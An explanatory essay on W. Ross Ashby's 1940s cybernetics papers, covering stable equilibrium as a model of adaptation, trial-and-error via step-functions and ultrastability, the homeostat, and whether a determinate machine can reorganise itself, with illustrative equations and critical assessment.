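# W. Ross Ashby's 1940s papers on adaptation and the "self-organizing" system

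## What did Ashby want to explain, and what did he propose in 1940?

William Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist who became a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. From 1936 to 1947 he worked at St Andrew's Hospital, a mental hospital in Northampton, where his title, according to his *Autobiography* (Ashby, 1972), was Research Pathologist. He developed his theory of the nervous system privately, in a journal he began in May 1928 while still a medical student. His daughter, Jill Ashby, says in *Biography* that the journal had no relation to his daily work, and the British Library (2016) describes it as a means of relaxation.

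His subject was adaptive behaviour, meaning behaviour that suits an animal's circumstances and helps to keep it alive. Psychiatrists have an obvious interest in it. Many of their patients behave in ways that no longer fit their circumstances, and it is hard to say what has gone wrong without saying what the fit consists in. The difficulty is that adaptive behaviour looks purposeful. A bird builds a nest for eggs it has not yet laid, so the act seems to happen for the sake of something in the future, whereas each state of a machine follows from the state before. Ashby set out to show that a machine could behave adaptively all the same. The main dates, with the publication details that Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, gives for the papers, are these:

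- 1940: "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium", in the *Journal of Mental Science*.
- 19 November 1941: the date on Ashby's *The Origin of Adaptation* (1941), a manuscript of 196 pages.
- 1945: "The Physical Origin of Adaptation by Trial and Error", in the *Journal of General Psychology*.
- 1947: "Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System", in the same journal.
- 16 March 1948: the homeostat, the electromechanical device that Ashby built to demonstrate his theory, works for the first time.

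### The steps of the 1940 paper

Ashby had been working on the ideas in the six-page "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium" for years. The index to *Volume 03 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* has entries from 1932 for adaptation, reactions and environment, each "as 'circle'", and a 1937 entry for equilibrium in a thermostat. Since at least 1931 he had used a private word, "nirvanophilia", reminiscent of Freud's "Nirvana principle", for a tendency of the nervous system towards rest. On 4 May 1939 he noted that nirvanophilia was identical with stable equilibrium. That September he felt "near the solution" and wondered whether he wanted to find it.

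Ashby had three objections to the word "adaptiveness". It had no exact definition; people can recognise an adaptive reaction but cannot say what makes it adaptive. It implied purpose, since to call a reaction adaptive is usually to say what it is for. And investigators could not measure it. He wanted to replace it with a concept from physics that had none of these faults.

Ashby began with three solids: a cube resting on a face, a sphere, and a cone balanced on its point. After a small push, the cube drops back, the sphere stays wherever it has rolled to, and the cone keeps falling away from where it began. These are examples of stable, neutral and unstable equilibrium. All three bodies are at rest until something disturbs them, so nobody can tell the kinds of equilibrium apart just by looking. Ashby therefore defined stable equilibrium by the response to a disturbance. A variable, meaning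 any measurable quantity such as an angle or a temperature, is in stable equilibrium if displacing it sets up reactions that tend to bring it back. The definition allows for movement. Ashby accepted that a swinging pendulum is in stable equilibrium the whole time it swings, a claim he later had to withdraw.

Gravity returns the cube directly, whereas an incubator corrects its temperature through several steps. When the temperature rises, a capsule in the thermostat swells and reduces the gas supply, so the flame shrinks and the temperature falls. A fall in temperature causes the opposite changes. Ashby called such a closed chain of causes, in which a change in a variable comes back to affect that same variable, a functional circuit. Engineers now call it a feedback loop. A closed circuit does not guarantee stability. If the thermostat is connected backwards, so that warmth lets in more gas,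 the incubator overheats.

To handle many variables at once, Ashby wrote the change in each as a function of all of them. In modern notation, for variables x1 to xn:

dx1/dt = f1(x1, x2, ..., xn)

dx2/dt = f2(x1, x2, ..., xn)

and so on, one line for each variable. A neutral point is a set of values at which every one of these rates is zero, so that the system has no tendency to change. Finding one is a matter of algebra, and it leaves the question of stability open, since the balanced cone is at a neutral point too. One has to ask in addition what the rates do close by, whether they point back towards the neutral point or away from it.

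Stability has a range, so a system that recovers from small disturbances may not recover from a large one. A cube tipped ten degrees drops back onto its face, but one tipped past forty-five degrees lands on the next face and stays there. This range matters more for an animal than for a cube, because an animal dies if its variables go beyond certain limits.

Ashby then applied the definition of stable equilibrium to the body. If the blood becomes too acidic, breathing deepens, the lungs drive off more carbon dioxide, and the acidity falls. If too much light reaches the retina, the pupil narrows and lets in less. Physiologists would call both reactions adaptive, and both fit the definition without any mention of their purpose.

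These two circuits run mostly inside the body, but ordinary behaviour also involves the environment. The muscles change something in the surroundings, the sense organs detect the change, and the nerves carry the signal back to the muscles. Ashby therefore treated animal and environment as parts of one circuit, much as the Baltic German biologist Jakob von Uexküll had earlier described an animal and its surroundings as a "functional circle". This means that nobody can find out whether an animal's reactions are stable by examining the animal alone. For example, if a helmsman used to a wheel takes over a boat with a tiller and moves his hands the way he always has, he turns further off course with every correction, even though nothing in his nervous system has changed.

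### Must whatever persists be stable?

The paper's boldest claim is that stable equilibrium is necessary for existence. Ashby argued that every physical body undergoes small disturbances, and that a system in unstable equilibrium, once disturbed, moves further from equilibrium and eventually destroys itself. Any system that has lasted must therefore be in stable equilibrium, a deduction he thought inescapable. The idea was recent. Ashby indexed "necessary for existence" at the journal pages where, on 22 September 1939, he wrote of being near the solution. The same index has a more doubtful entry, "? animals stable", a page or two earlier.

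Ashby's own three solids cast doubt on the deduction. The sphere does not return when pushed, yet it lasts as long as the cube. The cone is a bigger problem because it topples but remains intact. The fall destroys only its upright position, so the deduction conflates the loss of a position with the loss of a thing. Anyone making the argument has to specify which variable is supposed to persist, because "the system" is not a variable.

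A second gap concerns time, since an unstable variable may move away from equilibrium slowly. A patient with a slow-growing tumour can live for years while the tumour keeps growing. Some physical systems also persist indefinitely without settling. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* (2025), gives the example of chaotic Hamiltonian systems, which are frictionless mechanical systems that can wander over nearly all the states open to them. Shalizi is objecting to a slightly different claim in Ashby's later book *Design for a Brain*, that isolated systems of a certain kind always go towards equilibrium. But his example also counts against the 1940 claim, because these systems persist without returning to equilibrium.

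Ashby could have saved the deduction by weakening his definition of equilibrium, and within two years he was trying weaker definitions. In the spring of 1942 he wrote in *Volume 05 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* that equilibrium "means not moving out of a given region", and he indexed the page under the heading that equilibrium "defines a 'thing'". On this reading whatever persists is in equilibrium, because persisting means staying in the region. The argument is then sound but almost uninformative, because it no longer implies that any reaction brings the system back, and that claim provided the explanation.

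A more modest inference is still reasonable. If a variable stays within narrow limits for a long time despite repeated disturbances that would otherwise push it out, something is probably returning it. Blood acidity clearly meets these conditions. But the inference depends on the evidence in each case, so Ashby was not justified in treating it as certain.

### One variable or the whole system?

In 1940 Ashby wrote that equilibrium belongs to a single variable. On 5 March 1944, according to the dated summaries at ashby.info, he wrote that it belongs only to an absolute system, which is roughly a set of variables that between them settle their own rates of change. The following example is an illustration, not Ashby's own, of why he had to change his mind. Take two variables that obey

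dx1/dt = -x1 + 2x2

dx2/dt = 2x1 - x2

The only neutral point is where x1 and x2 are both zero. If x2 is fixed at zero, the first equation becomes dx1/dt = -x1. x1 then moves back towards zero from any starting value, so it is in stable equilibrium by the 1940 definition. The same is true of x2 if x1 is fixed at zero.

Now let both go. Adding the two equations gives

d(x1 + x2)/dt = x1 + x2

so the sum grows at a rate equal to its own size, which is exponential growth. Start both variables at 0.01 and after ten units of time each stands at about 220. (Subtracting the equations shows that the difference between the variables dies away, so they run off together. The only starting points that lead back to zero are those where x1 and x2 are exactly equal and opposite, and the slightest nudge spoils that.) Each variable corrects its own errors, but each also amplifies the other's, and the amplification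 is the stronger effect.

We can't say whether x1 is stable without specifying what x2 is doing. The rate of x1 depends on x2, so x1 on its own is not an absolute system unless x2 stays fixed. The two variables together are an absolute system, and that system is unstable. Ashby could already have seen this from his 1940 equations, which make every rate depend on every variable, but his examples probably hid it. An incubator has a single ring of causes, so the result is the same whichever variable one disturbs and watches.

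Ashby's journal shows that he got there piecemeal. *Volume 06 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* summarises an entry of 20 August 1943 in which he proved that two stable machines can join to form an unstable one, which he called "the old problem". Three days later he withdrew another claim, that equilibrium depends on a circuit. The claim fails because if x1 decays, and x2 follows x1 without affecting it, both settle down although no circuit joins them. By 8 April 1944 he had the general statement that variables which are always stable apart may be unstable when joined. *Volume 07 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* describes an example he found that July, closer to his profession, in which two human reactions, sleep and aggression, are each "quite adaptive" but unstable in combination.

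Ashby took longer to reach the converse. In May 1944 he wrote that joining unstable systems must produce an unstable system, but on 22 December he wrote that several parts, "all unstable, can form a stable whole".

On 2 November 1944 Ashby also noted that an ordinary pendulum is not stable if one considers both its position and its velocity. A push makes a frictionless pendulum swing more widely from then on. It still passes through its lowest point on every swing, which is perhaps why it had looked stable, but its combination of position and velocity never returns to the old pattern. Ashby refined the idea further in a note to *Dynamics of the Cerebral Cortex Automatic Development of Equilibrium in Self-Organizing Systems* (Ashby, 1947). He wrote that, strictly speaking, equilibrium belongs to a single path, the succession of states a system runs through from one starting point, and that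 the path need only stay within a region.

None of this refutes the 1940 paper, but it does change what can be said about an animal. Even if a psychiatrist shows that each of a patient's reactions is well adjusted, the patient as a whole may not be. The psychiatrist would also have to consider the patient's surroundings, because they are part of the circuit too.

### Is adaptation the same thing as stability?

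Ashby proposed, only as a working hypothesis, that adaptive behaviour is the same as the behaviour of a system in stable equilibrium. He recommended the hypothesis because investigators could apply it by experiment. Two people who disagree about whether a reaction is adaptive can disturb the animal and measure how far the variable moves from equilibrium and how quickly it returns, without first agreeing on what the reaction is for.

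As a definition of "adaptive", the proposal faces two kinds of counterexample. Some stable behaviour is bad for the animal. A compulsive patient who goes straight back to washing his hands after a nurse interrupts him is returning after a disturbance, as the definition requires. Ashby had recognized the problem by 22 August 1941, when he wrote that brain activity will sometimes conduct an animal, "with great ingenuity, to its death", and that survival is a by-product. Also, some adaptive behaviour is not a return to anything. A salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies has not kept its own variables steady, though most biologists would call its behaviour adaptive.

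Ashby later dealt with the first kind of case by specifying which variables count. In a 1960 passage reproduced by Principia Cybernetica Web, he defined behaviour as adapted if it keeps an animal's "essential variables", those its life depends on, within limits. This definition excludes the hand-washing. But it also brings back some of what he had wanted to exclude, because somebody must now decide which variables are essential, and they can't do so from stability alone. The choice is fairly easy when the concern is an animal's survival, but much harder for a psychiatric patient who is in no danger of dying.

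Shalizi, who admires Ashby's work, calls Ashby's definition of adaptation "more than a little Pickwickian" in The Bactra Review's *The Self-Made Tapestry*, meaning that it gives the word a private sense at odds with its usual one. He makes the remark in passing, without arguing for it, but it seems fair given the examples of the salmon and the hand-washer.

Ashby might not have minded, since on 15 October 1943 he wrote that adaptation is an idea "which we bring to the data" and does not exist in the facts themselves. He compared it to "magnifying". If he was right, the word has no true meaning for his definition to miss. But then his 1940 hypothesis is a proposal to replace one word with another rather than a discovery about adaptation, and it has to be judged by the explanations it makes possible.

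In August 1944 Ashby noted that Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who studied conditioned reflexes, equated adaptation and survival with equilibrium. Three days later he noted that the American psychologist William James described the facts of adaptation as equilibrium "without calling it such". So the usage was less private than Shalizi's word implies, at least among people who studied reflexes and habits. James only partly supports Ashby, though, since Ashby had recorded him in November 1943 as stating that a machine cannot vary its behaviour.

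The 1940 paper uses stability to explain how an animal maintains well-adjusted behaviour, but it does not explain how the animal acquires that behaviour. The incubator holds its temperature because an instrument maker connected the thermostat correctly, and the pupil reflex is presumably inherited. But the kitten in Ashby's 1960 passage *learns* to sit at the right distance from a fire. At first its behaviour does not keep its skin temperature steady, but later it does, without anyone adjusting it. On 25 February 1943 Ashby separated the two questions, dividing adaptation into the adapted state and "the process of finding this state". Some weeks later, after trying to list the causes of non-adaptation, he concluded that non-adaptation is normal and that adaptation occurs only if there is some special reason for it. By then he had spent more than two years looking for that reason in a machine's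 search for a stable arrangement.

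## How can a machine arrive at adaptive behaviour by trial and error?

Ashby answered this question in a 1945 paper, "The Physical Origin of Adaptation by Trial and Error". Psychologists used "trial and error" for the way an animal in a new situation does one thing after another until something works. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) gives the example of a kitten meeting a fire for the first time, which may walk almost into it, spit at it, dab at it with a paw, or crouch and stalk it. He wanted an explanation of such behaviour that would hold equally for an object with no aims. According to the summaries at ashby.info, he wrote on 24 November 1942 that his theory explained trial and error "in terms of non-living matter" and did nothing more.

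Ashby had had the idea since January 1941, and wrote it down around the time of a severe illness, when he felt as if he had "swallowed a rainbow". He supposed that events in the cerebral cortex (the outer layer of the brain) correspond to events outside it, but that the cortex is more sensitive. If something outside was being driven towards the limit of its stability, the matching variable in the cortex would pass its own limit first, and the cortex would switch to a partly different organisation.

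By 8 February 1943 Ashby had submitted the theory for publication three times. His journal is the best guide to the theory in those years, because later accounts tend to use words that he adopted afterwards. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* fairly summarises the idea as a machine that varies its other variables at random whenever its "essential variables" leave the desired range. But in March 1945 Ashby was still writing "main" variables, and he corrected the word later.

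### Fields, step-functions and breaks

Ashby pictured the state of a machine as a point that traces a path as the machine's variables change. If there are two variables, the point moves on a flat sheet. Each starting state has its own path, and together the paths make up the machine's field. The field stays the same as long as the rules do, so a machine that starts twice from the same state behaves the same way both times. Such a machine may be stable, as the incubator is, but its behaviour can't improve.

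Ashby therefore let some of the quantities in the rules be step-functions, variables that stay constant for a time and then jump, as an electric switch does. He wrote x for the ordinary variables and h for the step-functions:

dxi/dt = fi(x1, ..., xn; h1, h2, ...)

While the h's are constant, the x's follow one field. But some states are critical. If the point reaches one of them, an h changes its value and the x's have a new field, in general quite different from the old one. Ashby called this sudden change a break. (Whether a fully determined machine can change its own organisation is a separate problem, which he took up in another paper.)

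The unstable pair of variables described earlier can serve as an illustration, though again not one of Ashby's. Replace one of its coefficients with a step-function h:

dx1/dt = -x1 + h x2

dx2/dt = 2x1 - x2

In this example, the critical states of x1 are 1, 2, 3 and so on, in either direction, and h jumps to another value whenever x1 reaches one. The system of x1 and x2 is stable if h is below one half and unstable if h is above it. At first, h is 2 and both variables are 0.01. They grow together and both reach 1 after about 4.6 units of time, so h jumps. If it jumps to 3, the growth continues, x1 soon reaches 2, and h jumps again. If it jumps to -1, x1 turns back, swings past zero to about -0.26 and then settles at zero along with x2. Since x1 never reaches another critical state, h stays at -1.

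In the spring of 1942 Ashby wrote down a theorem that layers of critical states "encourage" the point representing a machine's state to stay in the region they surround. That summer he added that this holds whatever second machine is connected to the first. Replacing the second machine with a different one makes the first start changing again until it reaches a new equilibrium inside the same region. An environment counts as a second machine, so the result applies to an animal whose circumstances have changed.

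Shalizi says in The Bactra Review that Ashby was trying to show that homeostasis, or keeping conditions steady, and trial-and-error learning are the same. Here they have the same outcome but reach it differently. In homeostasis the variables return along the paths of one field, but in trial and error the field has to change first.

### Selection without a selector

A bad field carries the machine to a critical state, where a break ends the field, while a good field lasts because it keeps the machine away from critical states. Nobody has to compare the two, and the machine needs no record of what has already failed. On 7 June 1942 Ashby concluded that it does not matter where or why a break occurs, because "any change is as good as any other change". That October he considered a field that is only partly stable. If it is likely to break, another will soon replace it, and if the danger is small,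 there is little to worry about.

Ashby recognized that breaks do not produce adaptation by themselves. On an index card in the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive's *Natural Selection*, he listed ordinary machines that behave differently after some critical event. A car that won't run after an accident might count as preserving itself, but a piece of elastic that snaps when stretched too far only makes it easier for its ends to separate. He concluded that "there is no general rule".

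The elastic breaks only once, so it has no supply of further fields. The position of the critical states matters as much as that supply. In the illustration, x1 ends up near zero because the critical states begin at 1. Had they begun at a thousand, the variables could have reached values that would kill an animal before anything changed. So the process can work without a selector only after something has put the limits in the right place. For an animal, the obvious candidate is evolution, and in December 1947 Ashby wrote that homeostasis is "ultimately produced by the gene-pattern".

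Ashby himself also compared his theory with Charles Darwin's. He indexed two journal pages of December 1943 under "Similarity of my theory and natural selection"; one of those pages also has notes on "Fisher's book", presumably by the geneticist R. A. Fisher. During 1944 he collected examples of selection from outside biology, including waves on a coast, the distillation of alcohol from water, and the rule that bad money drives out good. In the preface to his 1952 book, he wrote that successful species tend to replace unsuccessful ones because the dead cannot breed, and that stable patterns of behaviour in a nervous system likewise tend to replace unstable ones because the unstable tends to destroy itself.

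The parallel with natural selection fails in one important respect, because the machine described so far cannot accumulate small improvements. In natural selection, the survivors in a population pass on most of what they have. The machine has only one field at a time and loses all of it at a break, even if that field was nearly good enough. Greif (2018), in *The Action of the Brain*, reads Ashby's mechanism as random variation followed by selection, and adds that on the Darwinian model variation alters parts of an existing structure and usually spares whatever already works. That fits the theory as Ashby later developed it. The simple version doesn't protect what already works, which makes it very slow.

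### Does the search have to succeed?

In his 1947 *Psychometrika* paper (the one with "Self-Organizing Systems" in its title) Ashby set out to prove that it does. If the cortex can change its organisation in many ways, he argued, the changes must lead automatically to more and more states of equilibrium. In its simplest form the argument concerns repeated chances. Suppose that each new field has a probability p of being stable, whatever came before it. The probability that m fields in a row all fail is (1 - p)^m, so the probability that the machine has reached a stable one after m changes is

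P = 1 - (1 - p)^m

If p is 0.1, P is 65% after 10 changes and 90% after 22. If p is one in a million, P still approaches certainty, but it takes about 2.3 million changes to reach 90%. For a machine with a single field, the chance stays at p however long it runs.

The machine is fully determined, so p reflects what an observer doesn't know about the next value of h. Ashby had noted in July 1941 that anyone who gives up knowledge of a variable must use probability instead.

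The paper's notes require that p not be zero and that the number of changes grow without limit over time. Ashby thought these conditions "merely exclude peculiar cases", but the theorem needs more. If p shrank with each change, from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, it would never be zero, but P would never get above one half. The fields also have to be independent, or nearly so, because a machine that kept returning to the same few bad fields would go on changing for ever without reaching a good one.

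As a safeguard, Ashby assumed an unlimited supply of fields, having no reason to think otherwise. A real brain has a finite supply, though it could be very large. In October 1942 he calculated that n breaks provide 2^n organisations, so 35 breaks would be enough for ten different organisations every second throughout a man's life. His arithmetic is right, since 2^35 is about 34 billion and ten a second for seventy years is about 22 billion. But this shows only that the organisations exist, and a machine might still visit very few of them.

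Adaptation by trial and error also requires the rules that connect the environment's variables to stay the same, though the variables themselves may change freely. Ashby said that a single change in the environment's organisation would wreck an established equilibrium, and that if the organisation changed irregularly "the whole paper becomes inapplicable". Regular changes among a fixed set of environments are less of a problem. He had written in July 1942 that if two environments keep recurring, a machine will go on breaking until it finds an organisation that is stable in both. This search takes longer because a field with one chance in ten of being stable in each environment has only one chance in a hundred of being stable in both, if the two chances are independent.

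Shalizi's example of chaotic Hamiltonian systems, which are frictionless and never settle, also bears on this theorem. On 28 February 1945 Ashby wrote that a dynamic system must proceed either to equilibrium or to infinity. Shalizi's systems do neither, and nor does the frictionless pendulum, which Ashby had declared not stable less than four months earlier.

The search ends when the machine's path stays clear of critical states, even if the machine never comes to rest. But a system that wanders over nearly all the states open to it will eventually enter any sizeable patch of critical states among them. If every available field were like that, p would be zero and the changes would never stop. In *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* Shalizi proposes replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor", a set of states that nearby paths approach and then do not leave. This would cover many systems that keep moving,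 including chaotic ones with friction. Frictionless systems have no attractors, but a brain constantly dissipates energy, so it isn't one of them. Ashby therefore has to give up his claim about all dynamic systems, but his account of the brain can probably survive without it.

### How long would it take?

A search that is certain to succeed eventually may still take too long to be of use to an animal. On 15 May 1942 Ashby considered the objection that a brain has perhaps a million neurons and almost no chance of setting them all correctly. He replied that there is usually no single right solution, because any organisation will do if it gets the equilibrium "where we want it".

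This is a good reply to somebody who imagines that the brain has a single correct wiring. It shows that p is larger than the objector thinks, but doesn't show how large. In February 1945 Ashby concluded that each added variable will often halve the chance of stability, so that a machine with n variables has a chance of about (1/2)^n. He had no general proof. In April 1944 he had noted that one can't deduce the chance for a whole from the chances of its parts, and that multiplying them is a separate postulate.

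If the postulate holds and 20 parts must all be right at once, each with a chance of one half, the search needs 2^20 trials on average, or about a million. At ten trials a second, the rate Ashby used in his calculation about the 35 breaks, that takes 29 hours. With 40 parts, it takes about 3,500 years. Ten trials a second is also a very optimistic estimate, since a kitten can hardly test ten ways of approaching a fire in a second.

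Far fewer trials are needed if each part can keep its own success while the others go on changing. Each of the 20 parts then needs two trials on average, so the whole process takes 40 trials if they take turns and about six rounds if they all change together. By August 1943, Ashby had found that the time needed rises only as the logarithm of n if each break depends on one variable and affects only that variable.

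The parts of a brain are connected, so Ashby had to explain how they could adapt as if they were separate. His solution was the part-function, a variable that is constant under some conditions and changes under others. While it is constant it transmits no effects, so a machine with many part-functions temporarily divides into sections that hardly interact. In June 1944 he defined a "distributive" system of this kind and proved that it can adapt by parts. In February 1945 he argued that there is no other way, since any system that adapts by parts must have most of the same features. By August he was calling a machine that merely changes fields until one is stable "ultrastable", and he wrote that "ultrastability is not enough". *Design for a Brain* has three chapters on why ultrastability is inadequate in systems that lack part-functions.

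Ashby accepted the speed objection to the simple mechanism, so the question is whether part-functions answer it. An example in the same book makes this look difficult. An engine driver closes the throttle by bending his elbow, then moves to the other side of the cab, where the same movement opens it. Whether an action is right depends on what everything else is doing, so it is hard to see how the nerve cells that control the elbow could find the right movement on their own.

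Ashby's answer has to be that only a few things depend on one another at any one time. On 1 January 1948 he wrote that the average number of active part-functions should not exceed six to ten if a stable set is to be found soon. If each has a one-half chance of success, that means between 64 and about a thousand trials, which an animal might manage. In April 1945 he had written that the world must also contain a large proportion of part-functions if it is to be suitable for adaptation. This seems true of a kitten by a fire, since the right distance to sit at doesn't depend on how the kitten catches mice. It is less obviously true of riding a bicycle, where steering, balance and speed all affect one another.

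New learning could still destroy old learning. In October 1942 Ashby asked himself whether acquiring a new reaction upsets all the earlier ones, as his theory demanded. "The answer seems to be 'yes'", he wrote, though in some cases the upset may be zero. Part-functions reduce the damage because a break in one section can leave the others unchanged, but only as long as few part-functions are active at once.

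### The homeostat and Turing's letter

Ashby built the simple mechanism in hardware as the homeostat. Asaro dates it to 1947, and Ashby had made a workable unit by that May, but the complete machine first worked in March 1948. It consisted of four connected units. According to the historian Andrew Pickering (2010), each unit turned an input current into an output current, and contained a relay, a stepping switch and a needle dipping into water with a voltage across it. The needle's position was the ordinary variable and the switch's position was the step-function. If the needle strayed too far, the switch moved on and changed how the unit responded to the others. A single unit was inert, but connected units went on changing until they reached equilibrium. The homeostat could show that the mechanism works, but with only four units it could not test whether the mechanism is fast enough for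 a brain.

In a letter of November 1946, the mathematician Alan Turing (1946) suggested that Ashby do his experiments on the ACE, an early digital computer planned by the National Physical Laboratory, "instead of building a special machine". His reason, quoted by Greif, was that the ACE, given suitable instructions, could model any other machine without any change to its design, so it could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them" in the way Ashby described. But the ACE was still a design, and a smaller version of it first ran in 1950. Ashby wrote down the principles of his own machine, the homeostat, on 25 November and had built part of a unit by the end of the year. He came to agree with Turing about what the computer could do. In June 1948 he noted that the ACE could imitate the homeostat "if the operator knows the trick", and a letter summarised by Archives Hub shows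 that he later told Turing much the same.

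## How can a fully determined machine change its own organisation?

Trial and error, as Ashby explained it, needs a machine that acquires new rules without anyone altering it. He set out to show that such a machine is possible in a four-page paper, "Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System" (1947). He thought there was good evidence that the nervous system is a physical and chemical system in which each state determines the next, and that it also reorganises itself, so that an animal comes to behave in new ways. He wrote that many people had denied that a machine could have both properties.

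In 1943 Ashby recorded William James as stating that a machine cannot vary its behaviour. This view is plausible because a machine does what its construction makes it do. If it starts to do something else, its construction must have changed, presumably from outside, as when a mechanic replaces a gear. If that is right, a brain that reorganises itself can't be a machine.

### What counts as a machine, and as its organisation?

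Ashby defined a machine as an absolute system, a set of variables whose rates of change depend only on their own present values:

dxi/dt = fi(x1, ..., xn), with one such line for each variable

Time does not appear on the right-hand side of the equations. If it did, the machine could be in the same state on Monday and Tuesday but behave differently, and nobody could repeat an experiment on it. According to the summaries at ashby.info, Ashby concluded in late July 1943 that reproducible behaviour and the absence of time from the right-hand side are the same requirement. By 11 September he had six definitions of such a system and a proof that they were equivalent. He called these systems "complete" until January 1944, when he decided that "absolute" was the better word.

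Many sets of variables fail this test. The temperature inside an incubator is not an absolute system if the room gets cold at night, because the same inside temperature can then lead to different results. The remedy is to add the missing variable, here the temperature of the room. For a pendulum the missing variable is its velocity. (Adding a clock reading would always satisfy the letter of the definition, since a clock advances at a constant rate. But then no state would ever recur, and nobody could check whether the machine behaves the same way twice.)

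The machine's organisation is the set of functions f1 to fn, meaning the mathematical form of its rules, so two machines made of different materials can have the same organisation. An incubator keeps its organisation while its temperature rises and falls, but gets a new one if somebody connects the thermostat backwards. If somebody tips a cube onto its next face, it behaves differently because it now returns to a different position. But its field is the same as before, so on the 1947 definition its organisation hasn't changed. In March 1942, Ashby had considered what to call cases like this.

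These definitions seem at first to prove James right. If a machine is determinate because its f's are fixed, and its organisation is its f's, then its organisation is fixed too.

### The hidden switch

Ashby's way out was to look at part of the machine. Suppose that the last variable, xn, is a step-function with two values, a and b. The other variables then obey

dxi/dt = fi(x1, ..., xn-1, a) while xn is at a

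dxi/dt = fi(x1, ..., xn-1, b) while xn is at b

Since a is a constant, the first set of rules involves only x1 to xn-1. While xn stays at a, those variables form an absolute system with its own organisation. When they reach a critical state, xn jumps to b, and from then on they form an absolute system with a different organisation. The part of the machine that excludes xn has therefore changed its organisation without outside intervention, while the whole machine remains determinate and the rules for all n variables stay the same.

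A small example, again an illustration rather than one of Ashby's, has one ordinary variable and one switch:

dx/dt = hx

Here h is +1 until x reaches 2, and -1 from then on. If x starts at 0.1, it grows exponentially and reaches 2 after about 3 units of time, at which point h jumps and x decays towards zero. Someone who can see only x finds it at 0.27 and rising after one unit of time, and at 0.27 and falling after five. The same state has led to two different results, so this person will say that the law governing x has changed. Someone who can also see h will say that "0.27 with h at +1" and "0.27 with h at -1" are different states, and that one law covers both.

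The hidden variable h must keep its new value after x has moved away. If h were instead +1 whenever x is below 2 and -1 whenever x is 2 or more, x alone would determine h, and x would follow a single law under which it climbs to 2 and stays there. Ashby had seen this by July 1941, when he considered a field that alters reversibly as a variable passes a certain value, and preferred to write fuller equations that treat it as "one constant organisation". The hidden variable therefore has to work as a memory, and in November 1942 Ashby wrote that memory "equals change of organisation". The memory need not be permanent. If h went back to +1 whenever x fell to 0.1, x would rise and fall for ever, and its organisation would change every 3 units of time.

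There is a technical objection to all this, which is that a jump has no rate. Ashby defined a machine by differential equations, and h does not obey one. In September 1941 he thought that differential equations with step-functions were "fundamentally unsolvable", but by the following spring he had a way of replacing the jump with an ordinary rate of change. For the example above, one could write

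dh/dt = 50(h - h^3 - s(x))

where s(x) is zero while x is below 1.9 and rises smoothly to 1 as x reaches 2. While s is zero, h rests at +1 and returns there after a small push. Once s passes about 0.385, h no longer has a resting value anywhere near +1, and it slides down past zero in roughly a tenth of a unit of time. When x falls again, s goes back to zero but h settles at -1, which is also a resting value, and stays there. The machine now fits the definition exactly, and x behaves almost as it did before. So the objection doesn't seem to do any damage.

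### How much can an observer find out?

In July 1944 Ashby reminded himself that a physicist uses knowledge of a system from every source, while he was "rigorously confined" to observing its behaviour. An observer in that position can find the change hard to foresee. They could start x at many values below 2, record what it does, and get a complete and correct picture of its field without learning that a critical state exists. They can find the critical state only by letting x reach it, and then h jumps and the critical state is gone. Ashby noted in November 1942 that breaks, or more exactly the surfaces at which they occur, are "destroyed by their discovery", and he suspected that this had "curious philosophical properties".

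But a hidden variable leaves traces in the visible ones. In August 1943 Ashby found that if a machine has n variables and some of them are hidden, an observer can still predict the visible ones from any n readings of them, each with its time. In the example n is 2, so an observer who already knows the law, and who finds x at 0.1 and then at 0.27 one unit of time later, can work out that h is +1 and predict both the jump and the decay after it. In summarising this result, Ashby remarked that "a machine may appear to show imagination". Presumably he meant that it appears so to people who look only at the present values of the visible variables. The spontaneity in the 1947 paper likewise depends on which variables an observer leaves out and how much of the machine's past the observer knows.

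### Does a change of organisation require a step-function?

The hidden switch shows that a step-function is enough to produce a change of organisation. Ashby also believed that a step-function was necessary. He wrote on 4 October 1941 that a system which alters its own organisation, "like the brain", necessarily contains step-functions and breaks, and the index entry for that page, in ashby.info's *Organisation*, reads "self change = break". His proofs came later. In February 1944 he showed that a "spontaneous change of organisation" implies a step-function of the time. On 2 August he proved that part of an absolute system is itself absolute if and only if changes in the remaining variables do not affect its f's. The next day he proved that step-functions are "necessary, as well as sufficient", for a part to change its organisation.

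The argument probably ran roughly as follows. The part has one organisation before the change and another after it, so its f's are constant in each period but differ between the two. They must therefore depend on something that held one value, then changed and held another. A variable that behaves this way is a step-function.

This holds if the change is sudden, but a hidden variable can also drift. Suppose that h in the example starts at +1 and falls steadily by 0.2 per unit of time, whatever x does. Starting from 0.1, x rises to about 1.2 after five units and is back at 0.1 after ten. Its behaviour has changed without a step-function. Ashby could reply that x had no organisation of its own to change, since its law was different at every moment. By his definitions that is correct, but it means that "necessary" holds only for changes from one settled way of behaving to another, and that he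 has excluded gradual change by definition.

A machine can change from one settled organisation to another without a jump in h. Suppose h stays at +1 until x reaches 2, then falls steadily to -1 over two units of time and stays there. In this case x overshoots to about 3.3, returns to 2 and then decays as before. In Ashby's vocabulary h is now a part-function, and he had been working with part-functions since April 1943. One can still define a step-function that is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and his note from February 1944 that "the change defines the step-function" suggests that he was content with this. But such a step-function only describes the change, and gives a physiologist no reason to expect anything like a switch in the brain.

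Ashby later applied the same reasoning to animals. The blog Strix Research retells his argument that an organism must be ultrastable, meaning that it changes fields until one is stable. He expected any experimenter to accept the premise that a determinate system does the same thing each time it starts from the same state. So if an animal used to react in one regular way and now reacts in another, something the experimenter wasn't watching has changed. This seems right, but it is harder to say whether the hidden thing jumped. A kitten that burns its nose once and avoids the fire from then on fits the pattern well, because its behaviour changes suddenly and is settled before and after. A skill that improves slightly every day for months fits much less well, although many small jumps would look the same from outside.

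### Did Ashby change his mind in 1962?

Fifteen years later, in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. He wrote that *self-organizing* could mean changing from a bad way of behaving to a good one, and *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes him as saying that "no machine can be self-organizing in this sense".

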